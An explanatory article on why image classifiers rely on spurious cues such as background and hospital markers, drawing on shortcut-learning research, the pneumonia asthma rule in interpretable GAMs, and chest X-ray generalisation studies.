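# Why image classifiers rely on background, colour and texture, and why their decision rules are hard to read

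## How an image classifier turns pixels into a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "sheep" or "boat". Since about 2012, most of the accurate ones have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the constants in that arithmetic, adjusting them step by step until the program's labels agree with those people have given to a large set of example pictures. Classifiers built this way have matched human experts at some tasks in medicine and field biology.

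Image classifiers also fail on pictures that would give a person no trouble. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the tags that Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, returned for three photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the top tags were "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The tags for a second seaside picture included "mammal" at 0.96, but "cow" was again missing from the top five. Three hand-picked pictures show that such failures can happen, but not how often or why. An obvious guess is that the grass contributed to the "cow" tag in the first picture, but checking this requires some knowledge of what the program computes.

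### From numbers to class scores

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue (Krishna, 2026, slides for a University of Washington course). A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, so one picture is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network works through this grid with filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) give their Stanford students the example of a 32 by 32 pixel picture and a 5 by 5 filter. The filter is three numbers deep to match the three colours, so it has 75 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. The sum tends to be large where the patch resembles the filter's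 pattern. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. The filter fits at 28 positions (32 − 5 + 1) in each direction, so the sums form a 28 by 28 grid, called an "activation map", which shows where the pattern appeared and how strongly.

A layer has many filters, each of which produces one map. If there are six filters, the next layer's filters run over the stack of six maps, just as the first ones ran over the three colours. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero. Without this step, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. First-layer filters often come to respond to edges at some angle or to pairs of opposed colours. Deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters, and are harder to visualise.

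Along the way the network shrinks its maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. Many designs, including the widely used ResNet-50, finish with global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average over all positions. This leaves one number per filter, which measures how much of that filter's pattern the picture contains, regardless of position. For each label, the last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers, which is the label's score, or logit. A filter that responds to blades of grass and a filter that responds to a muzzle enter the sum for "cow" in the same way, because nothing in the calculation marks which pattern belongs to the animal and which to the field.

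A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose the logits are 4 for "cow", 2 for "sheep" and 0 for "boat". The powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which total 63, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced the network now known as AlexNet, which brought this design into general use. AlexNet has 60 million weights and chooses among 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Li and colleagues note that another design, the transformer, has largely taken over since 2021. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information across all of them from the first layer on. When used as a classifier, it usually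 ends with the same logits and softmax, and the same kind of training sets its weights.

A trained model's *decision rule* is the whole mapping from input to label that it carries out, whether or not anyone can state it in words. AlexNet's rule is fully available, in the sense that anyone can download its 60 million weights, but nobody could tell from reading them whether the rule for a cow involves grass.

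### Why one pixel has no fixed meaning

The pixel at row 60, column 100 might show fur in one photograph, sky in the next and a fence post in a third, so a red value of 143 there is no evidence for or against a cow. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every number in the grid, even though the cow and the field stay the same. A rule such as "if value 40,000 exceeds 120, answer cow" therefore would not work. The classifier has to use patterns that extend over many pixels, and these patterns have no names until someone studies them and names them.

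In a hospital table, every entry in a column called "age" is an age, so anyone who can read the heading can follow a rule that mentions it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish such tabular data, where each variable is meaningful, from raw data such as images, where a pixel is not useful on its own.

Convolution deals with part of the problem. If the cow moves ten pixels to the right, the activation maps should move with it and their averages should stay the same. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) proves that this holds exactly for a network whose filters are applied at every position. Real networks skip positions to save computation. If a layer applies its filters only at even-numbered pixels, a filter that responds only to a cow's eye exactly at its centre will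 detect an eye on an even pixel and miss one on an odd pixel, so the average changes. One network the paper examines skips so many positions across its layers that exact stability holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

How often a one-pixel shift changes a classifier's label depends on the test. Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and shifted each by a single pixel, a change that people cannot see. When they shifted the crop window, a network called VGG16 changed its top label for 5 per cent of the pictures. When they shrank each picture, set it in a black frame and shifted it there, ResNet-50 changed its top label for 29 per cent. The second figure comes from an unusual layout, so the first is probably a better guide to ordinary photographs. More recently, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that global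 average pooling makes VGG-type networks far more stable, but that their accuracy still varies with the shift and peaks wherever the shift lines up with the pooling grid.

### What training rewards

Training starts from random weights and a measure of error, the loss. For one photograph, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. In the invented example above, "cow" had a probability of 0.87, so the loss is 0.14. For each weight, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times across the whole training set.

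Suppose that one such adjustment adds 1 to the "cow" logit whenever a picture contains a lot of grass. For a picture of a cow in a pasture, the probability of "cow" rises from 0.87 to 0.95, and the loss falls to 0.055. For a sheep in a pasture, the same adjustment raises the loss. If the training set has many pictures of cows on grass and few of other things on grass, the decreases outweigh the increases and the adjustment stays. The loss is calculated only from the label and the probabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether the evidence came from the animal or the grass.

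A *cue* is any property of an image that a classifier could use to predict the label. For the cow on the pasture, the cues include the animal's outline, its brown patches, the green behind it and any copyright line in the corner. A *context cue* lies outside the object that the label names, as the grass and the copyright line do here. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that a model can improve during training by using any correlation between images and labels that generalises to the test set. Training often favours one available cue over another because of differences in how easily a network can extract them.

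*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two origins of context cues. Some correlations exist in the world, such as cows spending most of their time on grass. Others come from how the pictures were collected. If all the cow photographs came from one photographer who signs her work, the signature would predict "cow" perfectly, although the link would not exist outside the collection. More photographs from the same source would not weaken either correlation.

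### Why a good test score can hide the problem

Engineers test a classifier on pictures they set aside before training. They usually split one collection at random, so cows stand on grass about as often in the test pictures as in the training pictures. A model that labels cows by detecting grass therefore does well on both sets.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave this problem its most common name and a small demonstration. They trained a simple network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out pictures with the same layout cannot separate the three. When Geirhos and colleagues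 moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the network had used position. (They point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular route, because its filters treat all positions alike.)

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so in conditions where the model is meant to work. Geirhos and colleagues use the word for the decision rule and call the cue a "shortcut feature", while Steinmann and colleagues often use "shortcut" for the cue as well, which is more convenient. Whether grass is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used. It may be a good cue for a camera that will only ever watch Alpine pastures, but it is a shortcut for a service that receives holiday pictures from the beach. Context is often good evidence, and people also recognise objects faster in the expected surroundings, though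 Geirhos and colleagues add that its absence affects people's answers much less than it affects classifiers'.

Beery and colleagues tested how well a classifier works in new places, using pictures from camera traps, which are cameras fixed in the wild and triggered by heat or motion. They trained it on 15 kinds of animal at ten locations in the American Southwest. It was wrong on 19 per cent of pictures taken on other days at the same locations, and on 41 per cent of pictures from nine new locations in the same region. Familiar scenery cannot be the whole explanation, because the error still rose from 8 to almost 20 per cent when they trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal. A rectangular crop keeps some of the ground, and lighting and camera angle also differ from place to place, so the experiment shows how much the error rises more clearly than why.

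An older common name for the problem, Clever Hans, comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited him in the early twentieth century, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. People who knew the answer tensed up as the taps approached it and relaxed at the correct one, and Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed. Von Osten was unaware of giving any signal. His public demonstrations resembled a held-out test set that contains the same cues as the training data, because someone who knew the answer was always present.

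Medical studies often report *AUC* instead of accuracy. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two cow photographs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two photographs without cows 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs of a cow photograph and a photograph without cows are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC is no better than accuracy at exposing a shortcut. If every cow in the test set stands on grass and no other photograph shows grass, a model that detects only grass has an AUC of 1. AUC also depends on how hard the cases are. Rudin and colleagues describe an example from fertility medicine in which many obvious cases inflated it.

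### Information, encoding and dependence

Claims that a classifier "uses the background" can conflate three things: whether the background contains information about the label, whether the network encodes that information somewhere in its layers, and whether the output depends on it. The network can encode information from the background without the output depending on it.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, show that a network can encode a property without its output depending on it. They generated pictures in which shape, surface texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to name one of the three. They then froze each network and trained a decoder, a single linear layer, to predict one of the properties from the network's internal activations. The decoder could predict properties the network had not been trained to name at better than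 the chance rate of 14 per cent, although less accurately than before the network was trained. Those properties carried no information about the label, so using them would not have reduced the loss. The decoder could even recover colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, whose weights are random and whose labels are worthless. Finding "grass" inside a cow classifier is thus weak evidence that grass affects the answer.

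To learn what a classifier's output depends on, a researcher has to change the picture and see how the output changes. Such tests can measure either reliance or preference, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have often confused the two. *Reliance* is how much a model's accuracy or output changes when a cue is removed or altered. For example, a researcher can paint a cow's pasture grey and measure how far the probability of "cow" drops. *Preference* is which of two cues determines the label when they point to different ones, which a researcher can test by putting the cow on a beach and checking whether the model answers "cow" or "seal". A model's output might hardly change when the pasture is painted grey, because the animal alone is enough to identify it, yet the same model might answer "seal" on the beach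 because bright sand and surf are strong evidence for that label.

Neither test is much use until someone has thought of a cue to test. An *attribution map* can be made without choosing a cue first. It shows how much each region or pixel of an input contributed to the model's output, and there are several methods for computing these contributions. If the map for the pasture photograph highlighted the lower half of the frame, the researcher would have reason to investigate the grass. If it highlighted the cow's flank, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model was using the animal's colour or the texture of its coat, because both occupy the same pixels.

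## Pneumonia risk from a table: a wrong rule that could be read

The columns of a table have names, unlike the patterns in a photograph. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a medical project found a dangerous rule by reading a model trained on a table. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes that project and applies a newer kind of readable model to its data.

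### The asthma rule

The project aimed to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of dying. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which costs less and avoids the hazards of a hospital stay. The team trained several kinds of model, and a neural network was the most accurate. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that multiplies the value in each column by a fixed weight and adds the results. On another dataset the gap was only about 0.02.

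One of the less accurate models produced if-then rules, among them "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)". According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals would have admitted most of these patients at once, some directly to intensive care. The patients probably also watched their breathing more closely and sought help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment brought their death rate below the average.

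The rule therefore described the records correctly but was dangerous for deciding whom to admit. A system that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low risk would take away the treatment that had made the risk low. Asthma was a shortcut because it would have stopped predicting survival once the model decided who got a bed. A test on held-out patients could not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana adds that an insurer who only wants to forecast deaths could safely use the same pattern, since the forecast would not change anyone's treatment.

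The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew they could remove it by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, deleting the asthma column, or relabelling every asthmatic patient as a death. They rejected the network anyway, because nobody could tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women with pneumonia. If they also receive aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct the error by changing one weight.

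The team inferred from the other models that the network had learned the asthma rule. They could have tested this by switching the asthma entry from 0 to 1 in each patient's row and recording how the network's predicted risk changed. But this kind of test requires knowing which column to check, and the team was worried about patterns that nobody suspected.

### A risk score made of graphs

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a *generalized additive model*, or GAM, on one of the project's datasets. Statisticians invented this type of model in the 1980s. The version with pairwise terms, GA2M for short, has the form

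g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here *y* is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, *p*. The function *g* converts *p* into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constant β₀ is a baseline shared by all patients. Each fⱼ takes the entry in one column, such as age, and returns points to add or subtract. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a combination of two columns, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which there are no fᵢⱼ terms and every fⱼ is a straight line.

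A function of one column can be drawn as a graph, with the column's values along the bottom and the points up the side. A function of two columns can be drawn as a heat map, in which colour shows the points. With the full set of graphs, anyone can work out any prediction by hand. Suppose the baseline is −2.197, a risk of 10 per cent. On the age graph, being 86 adds about 0.35, and on the temperature graph, a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If a patient had both, the fever added exactly 1 and all the other terms were zero, the total would be −0.847 and the risk 1/(1 + e^0.847), or 30 per cent.

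The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. Each patient has 46 columns: medical history, findings from a physical examination, laboratory results, and a few findings from a chest X-ray, such as "pleural effusion" or "lobe or lung collapse". Someone had already turned the X-ray into named columns, whereas a later model for the same disease had to work from the pixels. Training first fits a graph for every column. It then ranks all 1,035 pairs of columns by how much of the remaining error they explain, and keeps as many as improve predictions on patients left out of the fitting. It kept ten pairs, which together with the 46 single-column graphs make 56 terms.

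The finished model had an AUC of 0.857, or 0.854 without the pairs. Logistic regression reached 0.843. Random forests and LogitBoost, which each combine many small models into one that is hard to read, reached 0.846 and 0.849. Caruana writes that the new, readable model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks on these data.

### Finding the term and removing it

The model's second graph, for asthma, has only two positions, no and yes. The score at "yes" is below zero, so this model also contains the old rule that asthma lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to fix this. One is to delete the graph, which sets the asthma term to zero for everyone. Deleting it doesn't change the average score, because training centres every graph so that its points average zero across the patients. The other is to redraw the graph by hand so that asthma adds risk. The editor has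 to use medical judgement to decide how much, because the data only record how asthmatic patients fared with the treatment they received.

Deleting the graph removes the pattern completely only if no other term contains it. If one of the ten pairs included asthma, for example, the editor would have to change or delete that heat map too. The paper prints five of the ten heat maps, and none of them includes asthma.

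The other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, reach care earlier and receive more of it. The rule learner of the 1990s had found none of these patterns, so a team that read its rules, removed the asthma rule and then trusted the neural network would probably have missed them. The risk of missing such patterns is a better reason to reject the network than the asthma rule, which the team already knew about and could have fixed.

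### Why this rule was readable

Doctors could recognise the wrong rule partly because the columns had headings. With numbers instead of headings, the graph for column 2 would still have shown a drop, but no doctor would have had a reason to object. The rule was also readable because a heading means the same thing in every row, so one graph can cover every patient.

The neural network learned from the same kind of table, but nobody could read the rules it learned. A unit in a neural network adds up weighted entries from many columns, and later layers combine those sums. The effect of the asthma entry can then depend on every other entry in the row, so no single graph can show it. Catching the wrong rule required both named columns and a model that kept each column's contribution separate.

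A model with more terms is also harder to check. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The data had 3,956 columns, and the model had more than 4,000 terms. Its AUC was 0.783, against 0.752 for logistic regression. They examined only three patients, and for each one the six terms that added most to the risk. One patient's list consisted of chemotherapy drugs and related medicines, which makes sense to a doctor. But a list of terms that raised one patient's risk will not reveal a term that wrongly lowers someone else's, as the asthma term did. Someone could read every term in a model this size, but that is unlikely to happen.

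### Causes and codes behind the graphs

The asthma graph shows exactly what the model does with the asthma column, but not why asthmatic patients died less often. The treatment explanation rests on the doctors' judgement, and early admission to intensive care may not be the only reason. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021) followed 2,469 people in intensive care with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6 per cent of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4 per cent of those without asthma. All of them were already in intensive care, so admission to it cannot explain the gap. However, sepsis is a different condition from pneumonia, and these raw percentages do not allow for differences in age or other illnesses. Still, if something besides treatment protects some asthmatic patients,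 an editor who redraws the graph to show a higher risk may be adding a new error.

Other graphs in the pneumonia model reflect how hospital staff filled in the table. The recorded heart rate is 0 for 91 per cent of the patients, meaning that nobody measured it or that somebody assumed it was normal. The graph shows high risk below 30 beats a minute and above 125, with little change between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the line in that range rests on no data and is not evidence that ordinary heart rates are safe. If a hospital entered everyone's true heart rate, most of its heart-rate scores would come from that range.

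The graph for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory test that can indicate kidney damage, has a similar oddity. Most patients have a 0 there too, and the model predicts a lower risk for them. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem healthy. If so, the model is indirectly using a doctor's impression of the patient, which has no column of its own in the table. The column headings don't reveal this shortcut, and the cue would disappear in a hospital that tests everyone. The code 0 made the shortcut visible on the graph. If someone had filled the gaps with plausible values instead, a reader would have had much less evidence of it.

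### Equally accurate models with different graphs

Correlated columns cause a more basic difficulty, because different models can then make the same predictions. Suppose the pneumonia table had a second column, "uses an inhaler", with entries identical to those for asthma. One model might give −0.4 for asthma and 0 for the inhaler, another −0.2 for each, and a third +0.3 for asthma and −0.7 for the inhaler. All three make the same prediction for every patient in the table. A doctor reading the third model would be reassured to see that asthma raises risk. If someone deleted its asthma graph, the inhaler would still lower those patients' scores by 0.7.

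Real columns are rarely identical, but the effect can also occur when one column is roughly determined by another. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show this in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, using artificial data for which they know the true formula. The outcome depends directly on columns 1, 5 and 6, and column 5 is roughly the square of column 3. They trained one additive model on columns 1, 5 and 6 and another on columns 1, 3 and 6. The typical errors were 0.528 and 0.539. Random noise in the outcome makes an error of about 0.5 unavoidable, so the two models are almost equally good. Someone reading the second model would conclude that column 3 drives the outcome and would not see column 5 at all.

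The training method can matter as much as the choice of columns. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different algorithms for training GAMs can produce different and even contradictory models of the same data with equal accuracy. Models that used only a few columns sometimes missed patterns affecting rare groups of patients. In their comparison, the most trustworthy models were those built from decision trees, as the pneumonia model was. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that changing the number of columns, the number of pairs or the fineness of the curves can alter the graphs a lot while accuracy stays about the same. The "Rashomon effect" is a common name for such disagreement between equally good models, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

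To remedy this, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, propose adding a penalty during training whenever the contributions of two columns are correlated, which discourages pairs like the +0.3 and −0.7 above. In their experiments this made the graphs more stable with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues object that a stable graph isn't necessarily right. Given two identical columns, the penalised model uses one of them, chosen arbitrarily. In another artificial example, the penalty removed the correlation between two contributions but left a curved relationship between them, so their effects were still hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues would rather give experts several good models to compare. That seems sensible for the pneumonia table, which has separate columns for asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease.

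Caruana says that removing columns such as asthma from the data does not solve the problem. After retraining, correlated columns can take over part of the missing column's role, and the pattern is then harder to spot because it no longer has its own column. Caruana recommends keeping the column during training and editing its term in the model afterwards.

### How well people read the graphs

All of this assumes that people look at and understand the graphs. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this by planting faults in a table of census data used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the true age with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This created a spike at 38 in the age graph. Eleven data scientists worked with the model, six using a GAM's graphs and five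 using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an opaque model's prediction among the columns. Only four of the eleven showed any suspicion about the spike. One GAM user said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that two columns both recorded education. In a follow-up survey of 197 people, those with GAM graphs answered factual questions more accurately than those with SHAP, so the graphs seem to be among the easier displays to read.

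Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, compared people who had such displays with people who did not. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and a model. The group with GAM graphs got 44 per cent right in 3.9 minutes, and a group with ordinary programming tools got 59 per cent right in 19.7 minutes. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so blind guessing would score 40 per cent, although some of the wrong options were designed to tempt people who only glanced at the graphs. The comparison group also opened more hints, at least one of which contained an explanatory graph. The difference in scores may therefore reflect haste more than the graphs themselves, but people are likely to rush in practice too, and graphs that look easy seem to encourage it.

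Some graphs are also harder to read than others. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), 57 people rated how much mental effort it took to read GAM graphs. The number of peaks and dips explained 86.4 per cent of the variation in the ratings. By that measure, the asthma graph is about as easy as a graph can be, and most of the others in the pneumonia model are harder. The study measured effort, not whether people read the graphs correctly.

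Heat maps make a model harder to read because they spread the effect of one column over several pictures. In the pneumonia model, blood urea nitrogen has its own curve and also appears in at least three heat maps, paired with respiration rate, glucose and sodium. To see how a higher value changes a patient's risk, a reader has to add up all of them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested how well people do this, using a model of bicycle rentals in which the hour of the day has one curve and seven heat maps. The 25 participants answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly from the GA2M's graphs. They got 54 per cent right with the paper's proposed alternative, which draws separate curves for, say, working days and days off. Among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert, the figures were 31 and 65 per cent,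 so experience did not help with the heat maps. The size of the new design's advantage is uncertain, because the percentages come from only two questions and everyone used that design first, after a warm-up on it. The low score on the heat maps is harder to dismiss. Only 12 per cent chose the right answer when asked how long it would take for the passing hours to lower the prediction by 50 rentals.

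## Pneumonia from chest X-rays: a rule about the hospital that nobody could see

In Caruana's pneumonia data, someone had read each patient's chest X-ray and entered the findings in named columns. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gave a neural network the X-rays themselves. They wanted to test whether a network trained at one hospital would work at another, which to their knowledge nobody had yet done in radiology.

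### Three hospital systems and one network

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. Curators extracted the labels from the Indiana reports, and language-processing programs extracted them from the others.

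The share of X-rays with pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent (39 images) in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed slightly in meaning, because Mount Sinai's program counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

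The network was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional design with 6,963,081 weights. Zech and colleagues started from a version trained on ImageNet photographs, shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and trained the network to predict nine findings, including pneumonia. They made three versions, one from NIH images, one from Mount Sinai images and one from both, and tested them on patients they had left out of training. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

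| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, but 0.931 on the same patients pooled together. At first it seems impossible for the pooled score to be higher than both separate scores.

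### How pooling raises the score

AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in a pooled test set the two can come from different hospitals. With the prevalences above, about 73 per cent of pairs match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not. In another 2 per cent, the NIH patient has pneumonia and the Mount Sinai patient does not. In the remaining 25 per cent, both patients come from the same hospital.

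Suppose a program ignores the X-rays and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It ranks the 73 per cent of pairs correctly and the 2 per cent incorrectly. The remaining pairs are patients from the same hospital, who tie. Each tie counts as half, which adds about 12.5 points and brings the AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this test after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and got an AUC of 0.861, higher than the network scored within either hospital.

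The same arithmetic shows roughly where the 0.931 came from. The network scored 0.805 and 0.733 on pairs from the same hospital, so those pairs contribute about 0.20. The other 0.73 must come from pairs that cross hospitals, which means the network ordered about 98 per cent of those correctly. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient first would have ordered almost exactly the same share correctly.

Some of that ordering may have been legitimate, because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images was not rewarded for telling the hospitals apart, yet its pooled score of 0.862 implies that it ordered about 89 per cent of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. Either the NIH patients looked healthier on average, or NIH images happened to resemble those of Mount Sinai's healthier patients. Training on both hospitals raised the figure from 89 to 98 per cent without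 meaningfully improving the ordering of patients inside either hospital.

The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling the training data did not obviously harm its performance there. Indiana had only 39 cases, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for that score is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Pooling did make the forecast of performance too optimistic, since a hospital that bought the system expecting a score of 0.931 would have got something closer to 0.8.

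### The hospital as a term in a table

An additive model like the one for the pneumonia table would have shown this rule in a single graph. Suppose the two hospitals' patients were in one table, with a column headed "hospital". The odds of pneumonia were 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, at NIH. The natural logarithms of these odds are −0.65 and −4.41. They differ by 3.76, so the odds at Mount Sinai were about 43 times as high (e^3.76 ≈ 43). If no other column accounted for any of this difference, the graph for "hospital" would have two steps, 3.76 apart. That is a very large effect compared with being 86 years old, which added about 0.35 in the model of pneumonia deaths.

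Suppose an NIH patient and a Mount Sinai patient have the same cloudy patch on the lung, and the patch adds 1 to the log-odds. The NIH patient's total is −3.41, a probability of 3 per cent. The Mount Sinai patient's total is 0.35, a probability of 59 per cent. A doctor who looked through the graphs would see that the hospital term causes the difference and could delete that term, after which both patients would get the same score.

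The hospital term helps estimate probabilities at these two hospitals because the pneumonia label really was more common at Mount Sinai. At a third hospital, neither hospital's adjustment is right, but a network that has only learned to tell Mount Sinai from NIH will still score new images by how much they resemble those from one or the other.

Adding the same number of points to every Mount Sinai patient's score does not change how those patients rank against each other. This fits the results table, where the network trained on both hospitals did about as well within each hospital as the network trained on that hospital alone. A test within one hospital therefore cannot reveal a hospital term, however large.

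The DenseNet has no graph to inspect or term to delete. If it contains an equivalent of those 3.76 points, the effect comes from many of its seven million weights acting on many parts of the image. Nobody could find it by reading the model, so Zech and colleagues had to infer it from experiments.

### Changing only the prevalence

Any of the many differences between NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana could have caused the drop from 0.931 to 0.815. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five artificial cohorts from the NIH and Mount Sinai data. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5 per cent of the 20,000 had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The researchers trained a new network on each cohort.

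| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. At the extreme, the internal AUC had risen from 0.739 to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC had fallen from 0.732 to 0.641.

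The internal rise is well established. The external fall is less certain, because it rests on the same 39 Indiana cases throughout and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. But the internal and external scores in the table both follow the expected order, which would be surprising if it were chance. If the fall is real, the hospital cue both inflated the internal test score and left the network worse at recognising pneumonia, perhaps because the cue had already reduced the loss so much that learning the signs of disease could reduce it less.

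### Where the hospital is in the picture

The network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can identify the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues then used an attribution map to see where the evidence was. The last convolutional layer divides the X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid of regions, and each filter has one value per region. They skipped the usual averaging over regions and applied the network's final weights to each region separately. This gave each region three logits, which they converted with softmax into a probability that the image came from NIH.

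In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions gave a probability of at least 95 per cent, with a range of 21 to 49 per image. The corners were especially influential, and in some images the map highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The token is an easy cue because hospitals use different ones, but if it had been the only cue, most regions should not have given such high probabilities.

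The 49 regions aren't independent, however, because every layer combines neighbouring values. A value in the final grid can depend on a much larger part of the X-ray than its own square, possibly including the token. The map therefore suggests that the cue would remain if the token were cropped out, but confirming this requires a test on cropped images.

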